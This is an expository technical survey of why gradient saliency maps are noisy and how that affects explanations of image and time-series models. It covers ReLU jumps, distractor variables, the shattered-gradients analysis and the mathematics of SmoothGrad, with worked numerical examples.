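# Noise in gradient saliency maps of deep networks, and its effect on explanations of time-series models

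## What a gradient saliency map is and what counts as noise in it

A gradient saliency map gives each input value of a neural network a score that shows how much the network's output would change if that value changed slightly. For a photograph, the input values are pixels, and software usually displays the scores as a second image in which the largest scores are brightest. For a time series, such as hourly readings from a hospital monitor, the scores form a grid with a row for each variable and a column for each time step. Gradient saliency maps are one of several attribution methods, some of which don't use gradients, that assign part of a model's output to each input value. People use these methods because a trained network's prediction doesn't come with an explanation of which parts of the input led to it. The gradient map is the simplest attribution method, and many later ones are attempts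 to fix its flaws.

### From a derivative to a map

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) sought to explain single predictions, whereas earlier work mostly ranked inputs by their importance over a whole data set. They defined the "explanation vector" of a case x₀ as the gradient at x₀ of p(x), the probability that a trained model gives to a class. This gradient lists the partial derivatives of p, one per input. A positive entry means that raising the input slightly would raise the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect. On a classic data set of iris flowers, the vectors showed that smaller petals distinguish *Iris setosa* from *Iris versicolor* and that larger petals distinguish *Iris virginica* from *Iris versicolor*. A ranking over the whole data set would have shown only that petal size matters.

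Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers and gave the map its usual form. Their network computes a score S_c(I) for each class c from an image I. For a particular image I₀ they computed

w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

A colour image has three numbers per pixel and so three derivatives per pixel; they took the absolute values and kept the largest. They used the raw class score instead of the network's final probability, because a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. In a 2013 localisation contest, the maps located objects with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network was trained on image labels alone, without object positions. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives this definition and adds that the raw maps tend to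 be noisy.

The definition carries over to series without change. In the notation of Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, a series with N features and T time steps is a grid X whose entry x_{i,t} is the value of feature i at time t. The gradient map gives each entry the score

R_{i,t} = ∂S_c/∂x_{i,t},

with or without its sign. Their test series have 50 features and 50 time steps, hence 2,500 scores each. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, review early uses of the same derivative on DNA sequences and time series.

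One backward pass yields all the scores. The network first runs forward and stores the intermediate values. The computer then works back layer by layer from the output to the input, multiplying by the local derivative of each step. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the network's weights. A perturbation method, which alters inputs and records how the output changes, has to rerun the network for every input or group of inputs it alters. For one of those test series, that means 2,500 runs if it alters the values one at a time. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention cases in which such methods took hours for a single image.

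### ReLU units and the map's jumps

The networks in much of this literature consist of ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. (At exactly zero the slope does not exist, and software usually sets it to 0.) Two units are enough to show what follows from this:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1).

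At the input (2, 0.5), the first unit receives 1.5 and is on, while the second receives −0.5 and is off. The output is 4.5. In the backward pass, the first unit contributes 3 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, and the second contributes nothing, so the map is (3, −3).

Every other input that leaves the first unit on and the second off has the same map. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region but jumps at the borders. Between (2, 0.99) and (2, 1.01), the output of the small network falls only from 3.03 to 2.99, but the score of x₂ goes from −3 to −1. A deep network has a very large number of such borders.

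Many newer networks use smooth units instead of ReLU. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests four such image models, two with GELU and two with SiLU, along with the older ResNet101, which is piecewise linear. Smooth units remove the jumps in the gradient, but it can still change direction quickly. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that smooth units can also leave regions where the output is almost flat.

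### What the derivative leaves out

Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by analogy with a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight tells how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given input a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion: for an input x, a small change d and the gradient g at x,

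f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g·d.

The gradient serves as the weights. The formula omits ½·dᵀHd and higher-order terms, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries measure how the slope for each input changes as that input changes. The other entries measure interactions, or how the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In a smooth model, the error grows roughly with the square of the size of the step.

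In a ReLU network, by contrast, H is zero inside a region and the formula is exact, so all of the error comes from crossing borders between regions. Based on the gradient, raising x₂ from 0.5 to 1.5 in the small network above should lower the output from 4.5 to 1.5. The output actually falls only to 2.5, because the second unit switches on halfway through the change and adds 1.

Baehrens and colleagues described a case in which all the useful information is in the dropped terms. Three clusters of points lie side by side, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the outer two. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though horizontal position determines the class. The Hessian still identifies the horizontal direction, but it cannot give an orientation because moving either left or right leads out of the class.

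### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change in an input would change the score, but readers of a saliency map often want to know how much the input contributed to the score. In a linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the sensitivities are w₁ and w₂, while the contributions are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor who puts $100,000 into one asset and $1,000 into another, with capital after ten years equal to 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The second asset has the higher sensitivity, 10 compared with 1.05, so it is the better place for an additional dollar. But the first asset contributed $105,000 of the final capital, and the second contributed $10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second contribution, but its total of 115,000 shows that this is a slip.) Both rankings of the assets are correct because they rank different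 quantities.

The gradient times input method estimates each input's contribution to the output by multiplying the derivative, which measures sensitivity, by the input value. The estimate is exact in a linear model. In other models, it is subject to the error of the Taylor expansion. Setting d = −x gives f(x) − f(0) ≈ g·x, so the products add up only approximately to the difference between the output and the output for an all-zero input. At (2, 0.5), the two-unit network yields products of 6 and −1.5, whose sum is the output, 4.5. At (2, 1.5), the products are again 6 and −1.5, but the output is only 2.5. The problem also affects other methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, on sufficiently smooth models, any attribution method with a few commonly required properties equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is linear.

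Multiplying the gradient by the input also has side effects. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that an input of zero always scores zero, so if black has the value 0, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Analysts often rescale each variable in a time series to have an average of zero, so an average reading scores zero however steep the gradient. On photographs, the products tend to look sharper than the raw gradient, but some of that sharpness may come from the edges in the photograph itself.

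### Four faults under one name

Complaints about noise in these maps run together four faults that call for different evidence. From here on they have separate names.

*Scatter* means high scores spread over the map with no visible pattern. In Smilkov and colleagues' map for a photograph of a gazelle, the bright pixels match the animal only roughly, and many seem randomly placed. Scatter is a property of the picture alone, and it depends partly on how the map is displayed. A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, and the whole map can look nearly black unless the software caps those values. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile.

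*Instability* means that the map changes when the input barely does. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated this by gradually adding random noise to an image, always too little for a person to see, and tracking the derivative for a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivative varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. Baehrens and colleagues had described a mild form of instability in 2009, in which an outlier in the training data disturbs nearby gradients more than it disturbs the predictions. They proposed averaging the gradients over a small box around the input.

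*Spurious scores* are high scores on inputs that carry no information about the answer. Detecting them takes outside knowledge of which inputs those are, and the surest way to have it is to add such inputs deliberately. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a patch of random values and trained a network on the result. The maps had non-zero scores on the patch, which is a weaker finding than high scores, and Kim and colleagues add that noise elsewhere in a map need not come from irrelevant inputs. An input that is useless for predicting the label can also still affect the network's output, because training does not necessarily remove its influence. In that case the score correctly reflects how the network behaves, even though it is misleading about the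 data.

*Missed inputs* have scores near zero even though they affected the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with one ReLU unit, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, although changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

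Ismail and colleagues test saliency maps for precision, the share of highlighted inputs that carry signal, and recall, the share of signal-carrying inputs that the map highlights. Spurious scores lower precision, and missed inputs lower recall. How tidy a map looks doesn't determine either measure. A blurred map that marked the wrong half of every image would still have no scatter and perfect stability.

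### Judging a map by eye

A reader can check a photograph's saliency map by eye. If the photograph shows a gazelle, bright pixels in the sky look wrong. Ancona and colleagues warn that this check is biased, because people favour maps that match their expectations and may give a lower rating to a map that reflects the network more accurately. If a classifier recognises gazelles partly by the grass, an accurate map has bright pixels in the grass.

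Saliency maps are harder to check by eye for time series than for images, because nobody can look at 50 variables over 50 time steps and see which values matter. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) add in *Time series saliency maps* that neighbouring time points may not form a meaningful unit the way the pixels of an ear do, because the model may use a rhythm spread over the whole recording. Ismail and colleagues therefore built artificial series and planted the signal themselves, adding a constant to a chosen block of values for one class and subtracting it for the other. Since a model may not need every planted value, they also used masking tests, which replace the highest-scoring inputs and measure the loss of accuracy.

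### The rival explanations

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or only the limits of the method. One view is that the map is accurate and the network does base its decisions on scattered pixels. Another is that the gradient changes so fast from point to point that its value at any one input is nearly arbitrary, which is why SmoothGrad averages it over many noisy copies of the input. A third is that the noise comes from saturation, the flatness that hides x in the one-unit example. This view led to Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Others attribute the noise to training and network design, which may leave a network sensitive to irrelevant features. Time series have two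 more possible causes. A map may mark the right time step but include every variable measured then, or the pattern that matters may not be located at any single time step. In finance, the noise may also come from the data, because a model that has fitted chance price movements will have a gradient that reflects them.

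## The view that the map is right and the network is erratic

The simplest explanation for a scattered map is that the map is right and the network is erratic. Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, apart from rounding. On this view, cleaning up the map removes true information about the network. Kim and colleagues call this the hypothesis of "truthful saliency maps" and reject it. They trace it to Smilkov and colleagues, who built SmoothGrad on a different theory but conceded that nobody can tell in advance whether the noise "reflects an underlying truth about how networks perform classification".

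The hypothesis conflates sensitivity with reliance. Sensitivity means that tiny changes to the highlighted inputs would change the output. This follows from the definition of a derivative, so no experiment could refute it. Reliance means that the network used those scattered inputs to reach its decision. Smilkov and colleagues had reliance in mind when they suggested that the scattered pixels might be central to the decision, and that claim could well be false.

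### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples give the hypothesis its best support. These are images that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, although the network now puts them in another class. Smilkov and colleagues mention that early work on adversarial examples exploited the few pixels with unusually large gradients. The fast gradient sign method, which Kim and colleagues used in one of their tests, exploits all the pixels at once. It moves every input value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the aim is to lower a class score with gradient g, the score falls by about

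ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every derivative is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing each value by ε = 0.01 against the sign of its derivative lowers the score by about 15, although each value contributes only 0.0001. With random signs, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.04. So an attacker needs the pattern of signs that looks like noise to a person. If that pattern were an artefact of the calculation, following it would work no better than using random signs.

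Kim and colleagues also cite reports that networks trained to resist such attacks have much cleaner gradient maps. The calculation is the same for both kinds of network, so the difference must come from the networks.

This evidence supports the claim about sensitivity much better than the claim about reliance. An adversarial attack shows the effect of changing thousands of pixels in a coordinated way that is unlikely to occur in ordinary photographs, but not whether the network used those pixels to classify the original image.

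### A useful input that carries no signal

A network can also have a good reason to respond to an input that looks irrelevant. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recording. One sensor picks up a signal s, the brain activity of interest, together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Another sensor picks up only the disturbance:

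x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

If the signal and the disturbance are independent, x₂ alone carries no information about s. But a model that has both readings can recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The gradient of this model is (1, −1), so a map of absolute values gives both sensors the same score. An input such as x₂, which is uninformative alone but which the model uses to cancel noise in another input, is called a distractor or, in statistics, a suppressor variable.

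An input that contains only a disturbance can even score higher than the input that contains the signal. If the disturbance reaches the first sensor at double strength, so that x₁ = s + 2d, the best model is x₁ − 2x₂, and the second sensor scores twice as high as the first even though only the first contains the signal. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, state the general rule for a linear model with weights w. If a is the pattern in which the signal enters the inputs, the weights must satisfy w·a = 1, and they must also satisfy w·b = 0 for every pattern b in which a disturbance enters. When there are many disturbances, the second condition largely determines the weights, and therefore the gradient.

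This can happen without perfect cancellation. In a noisier example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes of brain activity differ on average only in the first channel. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04, which is sampling error. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first. They also describe a case where the inputs are different times rather than different sensors. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus from the activity just after it. The earlier interval then has a large weight, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it contains information about the response.

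A model can cancel a disturbance only if it affects several inputs together. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that no weights can cancel noise that is independent in every input. The model can only average such noise out, which tends to pull the weights towards the signal.

### What Haufe and Kindermans concluded

From the fact that both sensors have non-zero weights, Haufe and colleagues argue, one can infer only that at least one of them contains the signal. Their explanation is that a classifier is a backward model, which computes the signal from the data. A forward model describes the opposite direction, how the signal shows up in the data. For a brain-computer interface, which has to read a patient's intentions accurately, a backward model is the right tool. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs a forward model, and one who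 went by classifier weights could remove the wrong tissue. For linear models Haufe and colleagues give a conversion. The forward score of an input is its covariance with the model's output, divided by the variance of the output:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, f) / Var(f).

In the two-sensor example, f equals s. The first sensor rises one for one with s and the second doesn't vary with s, so the forward scores are (1, 0).

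Kindermans and colleagues applied the argument to neural networks in a 2017 paper that distinguishes the function a network computes, the signal it detects and the attribution of its output to the inputs. The gradient describes the function, and in their words it "tells us how to extract the signal, not what the signal is". For attribution they proposed PatternAttribution, which replaces the weights in the backward pass with products of weights and forward scores learned from data. With a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 5, the sensors read 6 and 5, the output is 1, and the methods compare as follows.

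| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | Change in the output when this reading alone rises by one |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −5 | This reading's term in the sum x₁ − x₂ |
| Forward score | 1 | 0 | Change in this reading when the signal rises by one |
| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 | Part of the output that comes from signal in this reading |

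All of these numbers are correct, but gradient times input does behave badly. If the disturbance drops from 5 to −5 while the signal stays at 1, its scores go from (6, −5) to (−4, 5), even though the output doesn't change. Kindermans and colleagues blame such uncancelled disturbances for the noise in maps of this kind. A small test on handwritten digits in their 2016 paper fits this explanation. The gradient-times-input map was crisp at first but got worse as they added noise to the images. The plain gradient map had background noise from the start but stayed fairly stable, which they read as a sign that the network kept using the same pixels. They judged both maps by eye and called the evaluation preliminary.

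It is harder to establish whether large networks cancel distractors on this scale. The 2017 paper tested VGG-16, a standard image classifier, one unit at a time. Kindermans and colleagues estimated the signal in each unit's input, subtracted it, and measured how well the remainder predicted the unit's output. The worse the prediction, the better the estimate. When they assumed that the signal lay along the unit's own weights, the estimate removed some information in the first layer but did hardly better than a random direction in the higher layers. Directions learned from data did much better. They concluded that the network works largely by filtering out distractors. This is evidence about the weights of single units, and it doesn't show how much of the scatter in a map of the whole network has the same cause.

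### Which question the reader is asking

Whether (1, −1) is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. The gradient suits an engineer who needs to know what happens if the second sensor fails. With x₂ stuck at zero, the output becomes s + d, and a score of zero for x₂ would not reveal this problem. A scientist who wants to know where the signal appears in the data needs the forward score, because the gradient would be misleading.

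Haufe, Wilming and colleagues take a stronger position in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026). They give an example of the same kind and note that the model's output is statistically independent of the distractor, which makes it doubtful in what sense the model "uses" it. When the heartbeat changes, both sensors change and the output stays the same. The output changes only when someone changes x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, and the gradient measures this artificial change. The ambiguity matters in practice because a high importance score for sex in a hiring model may mean that the model exploits a link between sex and job performance, or that it uses sex to remove its influence from other inputs.

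Haufe and colleagues therefore want a high score to imply that the input is statistically associated with the target. The gradient fails this standard even if the truthful-map hypothesis is correct, because the standard concerns the data as well as the network. However, a method that meets the standard can give zero to an input on which the model's output depends, which is a serious drawback for an engineer checking a model.

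Most of the usual alternatives to the gradient also fail the standard. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-input classifier in which both inputs contain correlated noise and only the first contains the signal. The ratio of the second input's weight to the first's is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is about −1.01, so the second input, a distractor, has a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the informative one. Integrated Gradients also gives the distractor a non-zero score, as do LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that vary the inputs. A simple masking test ranks the distractor as important too, because the model makes larger errors without it. *Scrutinizing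 XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported that many popular methods do poorly on a benchmark of such data.

Smoothing can't help here either. The model is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, leaving no jumps for SmoothGrad to average away and no saturation for Integrated Gradients to correct. This source of misleading scores is separate from any problems those methods fix in deep networks. In the analysis by Wilming and colleagues, the methods that gave the distractor a score of zero all used statistics of the training data.

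*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends that remedy to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method starts from a linear approximation of the model near one input, obtained from the gradient or from a method such as LIME. It then converts the approximation's weights into forward scores, much as Haufe and colleagues did in 2013. On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images with known answers, PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than other methods after extensive tuning. The known answers make this comparison possible, but because the images are artificial, the result is little evidence of how often distractors matter in ordinary photographs.

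### A random patch in every training image

In the main experiment against the truthful-map hypothesis, Kim and colleagues put random values in a 10 × 10 pixel patch in the corner of every CIFAR-10 training image. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Its first-layer filters span 3 × 3 pixels, so scores near the edge of the patch could reflect the neighbouring picture, and the comparison uses only the inner 8 × 8 pixels. The network classified 73.1% of test images correctly, compared with 74.6% for one trained on intact images. Its maps still had non-zero scores inside the patch, so Kim and colleagues concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful.

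That conclusion doesn't follow from the design. The small loss of accuracy shows that a network can do nearly as well without the corner of the picture, but it doesn't show that this network ignored the patch. There is even a reason to expect that it didn't, because Kim and colleagues used the same patch for all the images. An input that never varies in training acts like a constant. Take a linear model

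f = w₁x₁ + w₂k + b,

where k has the same value in every training example. The training data constrain only the sum w₂k + b. If k is 1, then w₂ = 0 with b = 5 fits exactly as well as w₂ = 5 with b = 0, and the data give no reason to prefer a weight of zero. Whatever value w₂ ends up with, the gradient reports it correctly, and changing k would change the output by the amount that the gradient predicts.

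Another reason a convolutional network would respond to the patch is that it applies the same filters everywhere. A filter that has learned to detect edges in the rest of the picture will also react to edges in the patch. Kim and colleagues' theory that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features before the output also implies that the patch influences the output. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the map misdescribes the network.

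*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) uses data sets built from logical rules, in which some inputs do not affect the class. These inputs are also independent of the others, so they share no noise that a network could cancel. Many saliency methods still gave them scores above zero, and sometimes the scores varied strongly. Distractors therefore cannot explain these scores, but the networks may still have some leftover sensitivity to the irrelevant inputs.

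A fairer test of the claim about reliance would add a new random patch to every training image, so that responding to the patch would generally lower accuracy. After training, the experimenter would change the patch in the test images, make changes of equal size elsewhere, and compare the effects on the output with the scores in the map. If changing the patch hardly affected the output, although the patch scored as high as the rest of the image, the map would be a poor guide to what the network relies on, even if every derivative were correct. The size of the changes would matter a great deal, because a derivative is guaranteed to predict the effect of only very small changes.

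## The view that the gradient changes too fast from point to point

A derivative predicts the effect of a change in the input only if the change is small enough, and how small depends on the function. SmoothGrad is based on the idea that for deep networks the change must be extremely small, and that the saliency map at any exact input is therefore nearly arbitrary, even where the output is quite steady.

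### A nearly straight line with an erratic slope

Two functions can have almost the same values and very different derivatives. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(x/0.005).

It never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line x. Its slope is

f′(x) = 1 + 2·cos(x/0.005),

which swings between −1 and 3 and completes a cycle every 0.031. At a third of all inputs the slope is negative, although raising x by more than 0.02 always raises the output. The slope of a ripple is its height times its frequency, here 0.01 × 200 = 2, so a ripple that hardly affects the output can still dominate the derivative.

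Averaging the slope over nearby inputs removes most of the ripple if those inputs span a good part of its cycle, because its rises and falls then cancel. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to x, the steady part of the averaged slope stays at 1 and the swing is multiplied by exp(−(200σ)²/2). For σ = 0.01 this factor is 0.135, so the averaged slope varies within about 1 ± 0.27. Increasing σ to 0.02 removes the swing almost entirely. At σ = 0.001 the swing is almost intact, and the averaged slope varies within 1 ± 1.96.

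### Evidence from one pixel and from untrained networks

Smilkov and colleagues argued that ordinary training gives no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly. Their evidence is a single pixel whose derivative varied widely while the image changed imperceptibly. This evidence covers only one image and one random direction of change. They called their explanation a conjecture and asked for more evidence.

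Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues had meanwhile reached a similar idea in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with a single number as input, random weights and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are close, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

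They explain this by counting paths through the network. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is on. Suppose that each input turns on half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both of any two inputs. A unit that is on for one input is then on for the other with probability 1/2. A path through L layers that contributes for one input therefore contributes for the other with probability 1/2^L, which is also the correlation between the two gradients. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001.

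Skip connections slow the decay. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, slows the decay further when combined with skip connections. Multiplying each layer's own contribution by a small factor β also slows it further.

| Network | Correlation between gradients | With 100 layers |
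|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | practically 0 |
| Skip connections, no batch normalisation | (3/4)^L | practically 0 |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation, β = 1 | about 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Skip connections, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.7 |

The analysis holds at initialisation, when the weights are random, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. The formulas also describe typical pairs of data points. Far more than a quarter of the network's units should be on for both an image and an imperceptibly altered copy, so the formulas reveal little about how their gradients compare. The evidence for close neighbours is the experiment with one-number inputs. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor* (2020), one of the papers that apply the result to saliency maps, suggests that the scattered pixels may reflect shattering. This is plausible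 for deep plain networks, but much less so for image classifiers with skip connections and batch normalisation.

### Trained networks with sharper and softer units

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on trained networks. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply their units bend. They replaced ReLU with a version that has a rounded corner, and varied the rounding until the unit was close to an ordinary ReLU. For each network they measured the expected frequency of its gradient maps, which is high when scores differ strongly between neighbouring pixels. They repeated the training with ten random seeds on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of the Imagenette photographs. In all four settings, the average expected frequency rose as the units approached ReLU.

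Since the architecture and training settings stayed the same, the sharp corners must cause part of the scatter. But the experiment measures variation within a single map, while the conjecture is about variation between the maps of nearby inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two by proving that, when neighbouring values within an input are strongly correlated, as pixels are, sharp changes in the network's function appear as fine-grained variation across the map.

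Mehrpanah and colleagues think a noisy map reflects a network that relies on fine detail, whereas Smilkov and colleagues described the fluctuations as "essentially meaningless". Mehrpanah and colleagues also think smoothing replaces the network with a different one, and they call the resulting difference in expected frequency the "explanation gap".

The rippled line shows that both descriptions can fit the same function. The ripple is part of the function, so a derivative that includes it is correct, but the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01. A reader needs the raw slope to study changes of 0.001 in x and the average slope to study changes of 0.1. The choice is less clear in a network with thousands of inputs, because small effects can add up when all the inputs change together.

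### How SmoothGrad works

SmoothGrad replaces the map at one input with an average over its surroundings:

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every input value.
3. Compute the gradient map of the noisy copy.
4. Repeat this n times with new noise and average the maps entry by entry.

With M(x) for the gradient map at x and εₖ for the k-th noise pattern, the result is

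M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)].

In the small network from earlier, f = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1), averaging over noisy copies turns a jump in the score into a gradual change. With x₁ = 2, the score of x₂ jumps from −3 to −1 as x₂ passes 1. If σ is 0.1 and x₂ is 0.99, then 46% of the noisy copies have x₂ above 1, and the average score is −3 + 2·0.46 = −2.08. At x₂ = 1.01, the average score is −1.92.

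Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10–20% of the difference between the largest and smallest input values. They chose this range by eye to balance the sharpness of the map against keeping the structure of the image, and noted that the best noise level varies from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so averaging 50 samples reduces the error to about a seventh of the spread of a single sample, and halving it again would take 200 samples.

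Each sample needs its own forward and backward pass, so a map with 50 samples takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, say that people therefore use only a few samples in practice, which makes the result less precise. Sampling is sometimes avoidable. In the small network, the 46% figure can be calculated directly from the normal distribution. Hill and colleagues' method, SmoothDiff, breaks the average derivative down across the network and smooths only the non-linear units. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also avoids repeated noisy runs, by using a formula to soften the on-off decisions inside the network.

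Blurring the finished map takes even less computation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares this with SmoothGrad for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The blurred maps located objects significantly better, except for gradient times input on one network, ResNet18. Blurring averages the scores of neighbouring pixels at a single input and uses no information about the gradient at other inputs, so its success shows that a map can improve on a localisation test for reasons unrelated to Smilkov and colleagues' conjecture.

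The SmoothGrad paper compared saliency maps by eye and found, in a random sample of 200 images, that SmoothGrad's were consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background, which the conjecture about rapidly changing gradients doesn't predict. The paper conceded that this might be because random noise affects some textures more than others.

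### Does the average predict the network better?

If the slope at one point is nearly arbitrary, the averaged slope should be better at predicting what the network does nearby. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, tested this on trained networks. They took an image, used a gradient to predict the class score at random points within a given distance, and compared the predictions with the actual scores. The distance is the length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of squared changes in all the pixel values. These are the mean squared errors for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

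| Largest distance from the image | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad with a second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.00098 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.086 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Averaging reduced the squared error by a factor of between 10 and 23, and by a factor of more than 100 on two simpler data sets, MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST. All of the plain gradient's error comes from crossing borders between linear regions. A step of length 0.25 changes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by less than 0.005 on average, but even steps that small crossed enough borders to spoil the prediction.

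This is the best direct support for the conjecture, but it doesn't cover SmoothGrad as people usually run it. Torop and colleagues matched the noise to the distance and never used more than 0.018 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual noise level of 10–20% of that range is at least five times as large. Averaging over that much noise describes the effect of much larger changes and may describe the effect of small ones poorly.

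They also used the gradients for adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.4 along the plain gradient left 34% of predictions unchanged, compared with 17% for a change of the same length along the SmoothGrad direction and 98.5% for one in a random direction. For changes of this size, the smoothed map is therefore a better guide than the raw map to what the network is sensitive to, even though the success of gradient-based attacks had been the best argument for trusting the raw map.

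### What SmoothGrad computes

Suppose someone smoothed the network itself, replacing its output at x with the average output over noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + ε).

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the expected SmoothGrad map is exactly the gradient of the smoothed network f_σ. This holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. A map from a finite number of samples estimates this gradient. The smoothed network has derivatives of every order even if f is a ReLU network, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* gives a bound on how fast its gradient can change. The bound is proportional to 1/σ, so doubling σ halves it.

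Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, appear to contradict this. They claim that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They expand the average into a series, which for a single input with gradient g(x) reads

g(x) + (σ²/2)·g″(x) + (σ⁴/8)·g⁗(x) + …

The first term of the series is the raw gradient, and the later terms contain higher derivatives. Since no term looks like a smoothed gradient, Seo and colleagues conclude that no smoothing takes place.

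But the smoothing is in the sum. For the rippled line with σ = 0.01, the series turns the ripple's slope into

2·cos(x/0.005) · (1 − 2 + 2 − 1.33 + 0.67 − …),

and the bracket adds up to 0.135, the same factor as before. The higher terms cancel 86% of the raw ripple. The series is the Taylor expansion of the smoothed gradient, so there is no disagreement about what SmoothGrad computes. Seo and colleagues are right only in the narrow sense that the network's own gradient stays as rough as it was.

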